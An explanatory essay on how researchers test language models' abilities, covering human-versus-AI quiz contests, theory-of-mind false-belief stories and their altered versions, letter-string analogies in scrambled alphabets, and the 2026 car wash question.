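In a May 2019 match at the University of Maryland, four former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* beat the university's system, QANTA, by 190 points to 160. One of them, Roger Craig, recalled that QANTA sometimes struggled with "squishy questions" that required lateral thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Can AI and People Play Nice?*). By 2024, AI systems were winning many games. At that year's MIT event, GPT-4o won all four of its games and GPT-4 won three of six, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*.

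The 2025 tournaments paired people with AI teammates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analyses 24 games involving 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists wrote the questions around known weaknesses of people or AI. On the three-part bonus questions, the human teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. The AI systems outscored people by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions, while people outscored the AI systems by that margin on 11%.

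The writers meant to challenge both sides, so these figures don't mean that they missed their target on 45% of the questions. The results do show that the people rarely had an answer the machines lacked. At least one of a team's two AI teammates was right 77.6% of the time, and including the people's own first answer raised this only to 81.2%, so the people were right when both AI teammates were wrong in about one case in 28.

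The themed question sets suggest where people kept an advantage. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* lists sets on music and spatial reasoning among the most adversarial. In one music question, people tended to wait for more clues about Clara Schumann, while AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin. This may have been an error of timing, since a system that interrupts too early can miss a question it would have answered correctly at the end. Another AI player interrupted a description of a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to answer Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

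All these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so people's remaining advantage on text questions has probably shrunk further. The organisers have moved on to other kinds of difficulty, and TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* announced a June contest whose clues could include photographs, maps and diagrams. *LivingArena* (2026) replaces the human writers with models that score points by finding questions other models fail.

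### What expert writers add, and what they cost

Experts write fewer faulty questions, at least when they know the conventions of the form. In the 2023 contest, 57% of the questions from trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% of those from college students. Sung and colleagues found in preliminary work that crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they chose trivia writers instead. Even so, editors and players cut the 399 submitted questions to 182.

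Experts miss some mistakes in the questions. The Texas team asked which nine composers Copland was excited to be close to in Paris. The passage names Ravel, Roussel, Satie and the group Les six, which makes nine. The team's answer adds Webern, Berg and Bartók, who the passage says "also impressed him". The model named only three composers, so it was wrong either way, but a better model could have named the right nine and received no credit. In *Trick Me If You Can*, one writer fooled a model with a clue about a solid's area that actually gives the volume of a cone.

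*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) notes that when a model gets an obscure question wrong, a non-expert can't easily tell whether it reasoned badly, misunderstood or lacked a fact. The paper recommends questions that are hard for models but easy for people, but says good writers of such questions are difficult to find.

These writers are also slow. The Texas team spent five to ten minutes on each passage, with up to about ten people working together, whereas ANLI's crowd workers typically needed two or three minutes for each confirmed failure. A hundred questions spread evenly over seven tactics would give each tactic about 14. With 14 questions, an error rate of 62% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to show that the model was weaker at one ability than another.

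Expert questions also depend on what the writers believe about the model. The Texas team's pilot samples were small, so a few lucky correct answers from the model could have led them to drop a tactic that would have worked. Their original list included questions about mental states, but they didn't choose that tactic for the official entry, so the 62% is not evidence about that ability.

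## False-belief stories: can a model track what someone else believes?

The Texas team left other people's mental states out of its official questions, but psychologists have been writing questions about them for decades. They call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to predict what those people will do, theory of mind. The usual test is a story in which a character believes something false, so anyone who predicts the character's behaviour from the facts alone gets the answer wrong.

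### Kosinski's stories and their controls

Two plots are standard. In an unexpected-contents story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. She should believe the bag contains chocolate. In an unexpected-transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he should look for the cat in the basket.

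*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gave models stories of both kinds and had them complete sentences about what was true and what the character believed. Kosinski posted the paper in February 2023 and revised it several times. In an early version, GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text about people whose beliefs differ.

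But a model could answer correctly by assuming that the character is always wrong, or by repeating the label. Kosinski later added true-belief controls, in which a small change gives the character a correct belief. In the bag story, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is accurate, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. In the cat story, John watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket.

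The journal PNAS published the final version in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three controls, and reversed versions of all four that swap the foods or hiding places. For each of these eight stories, a model had to answer one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief. It earned credit for a task only if all 16 answers were right.

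GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compares with that of the average six-year-old. Studies of children typically use more lenient scoring, so the comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 60% to 20% when the controls were added, but the controls also raised the number of correct answers required from 4 to 16. If errors fell at random, that change alone would reduce a score of 60% to about 13%, so the drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. To detect a shortcut, a tester has to look at which answers were wrong.

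### Ullman's eight alterations

In the same month as Kosinski's first version, the Harvard psychologist Ullman altered one story of each kind in four ways (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). Each alteration removed the character's reason to hold the false belief.

The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the old answer, which is now wrong ("chocolate" for the bag and the first location for the cat). Ullman worded the question in two ways, asking either what the character believes or about something that depends on that belief, such as where John will look.

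| Change to the story | Why the old answer is wrong | Belief wording | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | She knows the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | She knows what she put in it | 87% | 63% |
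| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he comes in | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John can see the cat | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John knows where the cat is going | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the transparent bag with the second wording. Ullman originally reported an error there too, but then traced it to an accidental extra space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate with the extra space and popcorn without it.

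Some of the stories are less clear than others. If Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains either chocolate or popcorn. But GPT-3.5 still had to complete the sentence with a food, and the story mentions only those two. The altered cat stories also keep a line saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is hard to reconcile with the phone call. Some readers may take the line as a hint that John is mistaken.

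### How much should one failure count?

Ullman argues that failures after such simple changes should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average the results and say it is over 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorized the easy answers.

In this analogy, a single failure is weak evidence, because many people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. But they would get it right on paper, and they can work out many other products they never memorized. A machine that had only memorized a table would fail on nearly everything outside it. The strong evidence is therefore a pattern of failures on questions that can be answered with the ability but not with the shortcut.

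Ullman found such a pattern in GPT-3.5. After each of eight changes to the stories, the model still gave the answer that fit the familiar version, as we would expect if it was following a plot it had seen many times. However, Ullman altered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and did not report every variation he tried. Kosinski objects that failing a few tasks doesn't prove that a model can't solve any. His objection resembles Branwen's principle about prompts, but it assumes that a model that solves a task is tracking beliefs, which Ullman doubts.

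People also get these stories wrong. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave alterations of this kind to 757 adults, who failed on half of them. Everyday life provides so much evidence that these adults can track beliefs that we wouldn't take their failures to show otherwise.

A child's case is closer to a model's because, as psychologists have pointed out, a child could also pass the standard story by assuming that the character must be wrong. If a child says that John will look in the basket even after John has watched Mark move the cat, the child should lose some credit for passing the standard version. The child should lose much less credit for a mistake on a story that many adults also get wrong. The same rule seems fair for models.

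Ullman also thinks we may reasonably trust a child's correct answers more than a model's. Children have encountered far less language than a large model, so they are less likely to have learned the standard plots from examples. This is a good reason to discount a model's successes, but it doesn't make a failure with another plausible cause stronger evidence that the model lacks theory of mind.

The transparent bag may be such a case. Kosinski compares it to an intelligence test that poor children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was, and suggests that GPT-3.5 may not have understood transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) modified the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. According to *Understanding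 Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. That makes transparency look like an auxiliary demand, although knowing that people learn things by seeing them is arguably part of theory of mind.

Ullman has since acknowledged a version of this problem. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that adversarial stories can test general reasoning instead of theory of mind. They also think the two camps are often answering different questions. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind usually mean the models give the same answers as people, while critics usually mean the models don't reach those answers in the same way.

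Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the forehead is a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's success would not show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children.

### Faux pas: a misleading failure and a misleading success

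Strachan and colleagues also compared models with people on five standard tests: false belief, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" about situations such as lies and misunderstandings. They ran each test 15 times per model, in separate chats, and wrote new items for the published tests in case the models had memorized the originals. People and models both scored close to perfect on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and strange stories but did worse than them on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, beat people on faux pas and got everything right in 14 of its 15 runs, though it was otherwise the weakest of the three models tested.

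In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the official answer is no.

GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but replied that it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 said that the speaker did know in only two of 349 answers to such questions. The story never mentions what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is defensible if the question is taken literally, but it is wrong when judged against what people say.

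Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's failures. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate the right explanation without ranking it above others, or it might rank the right explanation as most likely but avoid committing to it. So they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right, which fits the third reason.

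A model could still get full marks by always assuming ignorance, because the right answer in every story was that the speaker didn't know. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, knowledge in another, and neither in the third. For instance, if Lisa had said that the new curtains looked lovely, she would obviously have known that they were new.

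The next table shows how three ways of answering would do on each question.

| Way of answering | Did she know? | Which is more likely? | Which is more likely, if her remark implies that she knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers what she knew and commits | No | Didn't know | Knew |
| Infers what she knew but avoids guessing | Unclear | Didn't know | Knew |
| Always assumes ignorance | No | Didn't know | Didn't know |

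A model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks on the original question, while one that makes the inference but won't guess gets none. All three models get full marks on the question about likelihood, and only the last version shows which model isn't using the story.

GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in both the ignorance and the knowledge versions. In the neutral version, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B answered the neutral and knowledge versions in much the same way. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its perfect scores therefore probably came from a response bias.

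Without the follow-up questions, researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models. GPT-4 failed the original test even though it could make the required inference, while LLaMA2-70B passed without reliably making it. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop it from inventing facts. That is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training for comparison.

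### Stories found by machine search

In 2023 Ullman decided against releasing a program that generates altered stories, because models could train on its output and improve without anyone learning what they had understood. Sclar, Yu and colleagues released such a program, ExploreToM, with their paper *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024). It builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact or watching in secret. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows, and it takes the correct answers from that record. A search algorithm adds a few actions at a time and favours the partial stories on which the target model is least accurate.

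GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on these stories and Llama 3.1 70B as low as 0%. These were each model's worst results among 18 categories of story, and the search had picked the stories because the model failed them. In a random sample of belief questions from all the categories, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories found by searching for its own failures and 68% on stories found by searching for Llama's, a modest selection effect. Errors in the official answers explain little of the low scores, since a human check of 100 questions agreed with those answers 99% of the time.

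It is less clear that the stories test theory of mind. About half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they ask about, so a model only has to keep track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' beliefs differ. The Llama model got 31% and 49%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are bad at tracking the state of the world, which they must do before they can track beliefs about it. Another possible explanation is that the models too often treat characters as mistaken, which would also produce wrong answers when the characters agree.

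Sclar and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model on the stories, as Ullman had feared. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on one older false-belief test and from 30% to 59% on another, both built from actions similar to those in the training stories. On a third test, with more varied stories, it rose only from 75% to 81%. On long conversations it stayed below 1%, perhaps because the training stories were short. The training helped, but mostly on stories like those the model had been trained on.

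### Newer models on altered stories

By 2026, most of Ullman's alterations no longer caused models much trouble. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight alterations, so that models could not rely on having seen the originals. They tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning turned off. The reasoning models did well on most of the stories about labels, trusted friends and phone calls. Claude did better with reasoning than without.

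Nearly every model still failed when the containers were transparent or the objects were placed on containers instead of in them. Across the four stories with one of these alterations, GPT-5 earned half marks on two and the other models earned nothing. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

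Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that a model that infers a false belief despite a transparent container has probably been explicitly trained on such tasks. Claude's reply is consistent with this, though training on ordinary text that contains the familiar plot could have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. The adults tested by Strachan and colleagues failed half of the earlier alterations, so the new stories need to be tested on people before the models' failures can be treated as strong evidence.

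GPT-5 did better in a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used a false-belief story in which the containers change places. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the right container in every condition, while GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that now stood where the right one had been.

More reasoning does not always seem to help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories with up to four levels of belief, such as what Anne thinks Ben thinks. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. They conclude that long deliberation harms this kind of reasoning, but they limited most models to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit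 would cut off English text, so some of the apparent reasoning failures may be unfinished answers.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory of mind tests but still make errors when the format changes in simple ways. It adds that a model that correctly predicts what someone believes does not always act on that prediction.

Researchers have also begun to look inside models to see how they produce their answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They found components that detect when a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components also work on tasks that don't involve minds, such as stories about out-of-date photographs. The researchers leave open whether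 the model has other components specifically for beliefs. The general mechanism differs from the shortcut of assuming that the character is always wrong, because it could also give the right answer in a true-belief control, where the character's belief matches the world.

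## Letter-string analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Ullman altered familiar stories so that the familiar answer became wrong, and researchers who study analogies have done much the same with the alphabet. In the dispute that followed, one side argued that the altered puzzles also required an ability other than analogical reasoning, and tested this by giving the model a tool for that part of the task.

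In one letter-string analogy, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Most people notice that the last letter moved one place along the alphabet, so they change k to l and answer ijl. The answer ijd also fits the example, if the rule is that the last letter becomes d. Researchers mark ijl as correct because people usually prefer the more abstract rule.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying analogy. They require almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a missing fact. Researchers can also make them harder in controlled ways. If the string to change is iijjkk, for example, the solver has to redescribe it with each pair of letters as a unit, a step psychologists call re-representation.

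### The claim about GPT-3

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy: letter strings, grids of digits with one cell missing, pairs of related words, and stories with matching causes. On the letter strings, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 also beat students on the digit grids but did worse than them on the stories.

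The puzzles that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that arose from general training on text, without practice on these tasks. They noted that GPT-3 did worse on letter strings when they left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", or put the puzzle into a full sentence.

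Websites discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 could have seen similar ones in training. Webb and colleagues invented the digit grids themselves, which makes prior exposure a less likely explanation for its performance on them.

### Scrambling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the letters into a random order and told GPT-3 to use this fictional alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

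In one puzzle, qahv changes to qahm, and the solver has to change kwbf in the same way. Only the last letter of qahv changes. In the new alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is kwbt.

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| kwbt | Moves two places in the new alphabet, as intended |
| kwbz | Uses the new alphabet but moves only one place |
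| kwbh | Moves two places but in the usual alphabet |
| kwbm | Replaces the last letter with m, as in the example |

Hodel and West tested 121 students and GPT-3 on six kinds of change, using the scrambled alphabet and steps of two places. The students did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 was less than 10% accurate on four of the six kinds, including the one above. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, neither of which requires finding a letter that isn't already in the string.

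Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people answered 75% of the simplest puzzles correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed nearly level as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell again when symbols replaced them.

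In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in later models. They gave the same kinds of puzzle to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models.

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
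| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the Latin alphabet and much worse with symbols. The models had to answer within ten tokens, so they could not write out intermediate steps, whereas people could think before answering.

Hodel and West argue that a general ability to reason by analogy shouldn't depend on the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with the next one" is the same in any ordered list, so a solver who understands it should be able to apply it to an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also interpret the models' decline in performance as a sign that they rely on similar sequences in their training data.

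### Giving GPT-4 a tool for counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet also requires the solver to count. To work out how far v is from m, the solver has to find their positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 might identify the analogy but miscount the letters' positions.

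They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Nobody told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered. Its response to the kwbf puzzle went as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in qahv and qahm. Counting from zero, they were 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It observed, in words, that only the last position had changed and that it had gone up by two.
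3. It wrote code to find the letter two places after f, and answered kwbt.

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code, but when it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who did the same puzzles. When Webb and colleagues told the version that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code, not from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code also improved its accuracy, but by less.

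They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, with distances of up to two places in either direction. It was right only 10.8% of the time. Picking one of the possible distances at random would have done better, so GPT-4 must have made systematic mistakes or often given answers outside that range.

An earlier version of the reply, of the same title (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), lists the errors GPT-4 made on 120 puzzles when using code. The counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that people averaged 51.5% on the harder set. With so few puzzles, the comparison would probably have missed a real gap of five percentage points between GPT-4 and people.

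"Human level" in this comparison means the average score of 196 online participants, not what a careful adult can do. Of these participants, 99 worked on puzzles with steps of one place and 97 on puzzles with steps of two.

The results varied greatly with the kind of change.

| Change to the string | Correct with code, out of 20 | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 | 0 of 1 |
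| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Add the next letter | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Sort the letters | 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Repair a sequence with one wrong letter | 0 | 16 of 20 |

All nine errors on adding a letter came from puzzles with steps of two places. In these, GPT-4 hadn't used code to measure the step in the example, and treated it as one place. In the only puzzle of this type that it solved, it had measured the step. This is good evidence that finding positions was an obstacle.

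Most of the answers in the bottom row followed a defensible rule, although the row looks like a complete failure. In a repair puzzle, the example shows a wrong letter changing into the right one. A solver may read this as "move that letter a certain number of places" and do the same to the other string. Lewis and Mitchell found that people do this too. Converting letters into numbers may encourage this reading. If we count every answer that fits a valid rule as correct, GPT-4's score with code rises from 58% to 78%.

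Memorization of the puzzles is less of a concern because GPT-4, using code, did almost as well on a new scrambled alphabet. Its training data could have included Hodel and West's puzzles, which were published before the data ended in December 2023.

### Does the task require counting?

In a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject the idea that solvers must convert letters into positions, since a person can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is the sixth letter of an unfamiliar alphabet. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the puzzles to involve no arithmetic, and that code helped GPT-4 mainly on the changes where numbers are useful.

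They also ran their own check, asking models which letter comes just after or just before a given one in the unfamiliar alphabets. GPT-4 answered correctly at least 93% of the time on every type of alphabet, and every time on the symbols. Yet its accuracy on analogies was lowest with symbols, where the simplest puzzles required only a move to the next or previous symbol.

This result is compatible with the 10.8% because the two checks tested different skills. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and the relation "next" and asked for the other letter, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked for the relation. To solve an analogy, a model must find the relation in the example and then apply it. GPT-4 could apply "next" almost perfectly when given that relation, but it was bad at measuring the distance between two letters.

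The two sides can therefore accept all these results and still disagree about what they mean. Webb and colleagues would say that measuring the distance between letters is counting, a separate skill that these problems happen to require. Lewis and Mitchell could reply that reasoning by analogy consists of discovering relations. Their reply is more persuasive for steps of one place, where the solver only has to notice that two letters are neighbours, than for steps of two, which require some counting.

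Stevenson and colleagues' results also suggest that counting is only part of the problem. They asked models for the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this task in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Llama fits the counting explanation better, since it had trouble with symbols on both tasks.

Lewis and Mitchell's tests with digit grids add evidence for both sides. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed (81% with digits and 79% with symbols). They left out grids in which digits go up or down, because symbols have no natural order. Unfamiliar symbols therefore made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy when it didn't need to know their order, as Webb and colleagues would expect.

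When Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell from the end of the grid to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. This change involves no unfamiliar alphabet, and difficulty with counting can't easily explain the result. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions on a simple grid, so it had not merely overlooked the gap. It may have relied on the answer being the next item in the text, which is what language models learn to predict.

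### Did the code isolate the ability or replace part of it?

In the kwbf example, the code only looked up letters and positions. GPT-4 identified what had changed, chose a rule and worked out where to apply it. It also chose to convert the letters into numbers, which Webb and colleagues compare to how people solve an unfamiliar problem by mapping it onto a familiar one. If the test targets the ability to find and transfer a rule, GPT-4 did most of that without the tool.

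However, converting the letters to numbers also removes what made the puzzle unfamiliar. Changing 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17 is an ordinary number pattern, and GPT-4 had probably seen many like it. Its success with the numbers doesn't show that it could have found the same rule among the letters, even if it had known their order perfectly.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* itself recommends letter strings as a test of re-representation. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets the failures in unfamiliar alphabets as a sign of trouble with re-representation, among other things. If so, GPT-4 without code lacked part of this ability, or at least failed to use it, and the code tool gave it a useful way to redescribe the problem.

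An experiment could separate the two explanations by supplying the order of the letters without turning them into numbers. Testers would write puzzles in a new scrambled alphabet, turn off code execution, and give each puzzle in four versions. The first would show only the alphabet. The second would add a list of each letter's neighbours up to two places away, with entries such as "t is two after f" in random order. The third would instead add an equally long list of irrelevant facts about the letters, to check whether extra text alone makes a difference. The fourth would replace every letter with its position in the alphabet.

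| Version | Accuracy if finding positions is the obstacle | Accuracy if unfamiliarity is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet only | Low | Low |
| Alphabet and list of neighbours | High | Low |
| Alphabet and irrelevant list | Low | Low |
| Numbers in place of letters | High | High |

The two explanations make different predictions only for the version with the list of neighbours. An intermediate result on that version would suggest that both obstacles matter. Both explanations predict success on the last version, which is the closest to Webb and colleagues' experiment. The testers would also need to give all four versions to people, and to ask the model for entries from the list separately to make sure it can use the list.

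### Is robustness part of the ability?

If someone could find the next letter only in the usual alphabet, we would doubt that they understood what "next" means. The ability therefore includes some robustness to changes of alphabet, and a model that solves only familiar puzzles has at most a narrow version of it.

But humans also do worse when the puzzles change. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's accuracy fell from 75% on the simplest puzzles to 36% on those that required one further generalization, such as treating pairs of letters as units, and 26% on those that required three. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters on puzzles that required one generalization. If reasoning by analogy required steady accuracy across all these changes, people couldn't do it either.

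Consistent scores across alphabets are better evidence of how a solver will do on a new kind of list than a high score in one alphabet. GPT-4o got 85% of the puzzles right in the Latin alphabet but only 48% with symbols. The children tested by Stevenson and colleagues got about a third wrong in every alphabet, but they seem to have understood that the alphabet didn't matter.

It seems reasonable to require robustness to changes that don't affect a task's other demands. People's results are only a rough guide to which changes these are, because a change that adds no difficulty for people may add a lot for a model. Reading along an unfamiliar list, for example, is easy for an eight-year-old but was hard for GPT-4. Testers therefore need to measure such demands separately for each model.

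### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

In November 2026, Long and colleagues reported how five newer models did on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles, with 600 puzzles for each step size.

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
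| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The failure that started the dispute almost disappeared with GPT-5.4, which solved 89.3% of the puzzles with steps of one place even at low reasoning effort. But Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could run code, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 has learnt to track letter positions in an unfamiliar alphabet without it. They also used a single scrambled alphabet from a public set of puzzles, which may have been in the models' training data. Repeating the test with a new alphabet would check for this, as it did for GPT-4.

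GLM-5.3's accuracy halved when the step grew from one place to two, although the kinds of change were the same, as we would expect if it had trouble counting. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy barely fell, but it solved only 3% of the repair puzzles with steps of two places, and about 75% of the others. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of Qwen's errors may have followed another valid rule, as most of GPT-4's did on repair puzzles.

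## The car wash question and its controlled versions

The best-known probe of 2026 came from a Mastodon post. In February, a user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News.

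The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question tests whether a model notices an unstated condition when an obvious cue, here the short distance, suggests the wrong answer.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 models correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were sometimes right, and 33 were never right.

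Over ten runs, the models gave 106 correct answers out of 530, or 20%, about the same as the 21% on the single attempt, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition. Repetition showed that nearly half of the correct answers came from five reliable models and the rest from models that might give either answer.

The written reasons showed that some correct answers were lucky. On the single attempt, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing the extra food causes pollution. In the ten reruns, it made the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

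Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said drive. Seven models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. (The post says that people beat 48 of the models, but its scores put the number at 46, including GPT-5.) The comparison is loose because each person answered only once, so the 71.5% may be people who would always say drive, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers when asked repeatedly. Some of the people who chose walk may have pressed a button without reading carefully.

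### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question, including one quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user intends. Others suggested that a model should ask why the user is going to the car wash, but Danilevsky's colleague Chris Hay replied that this "would get annoying really quickly".

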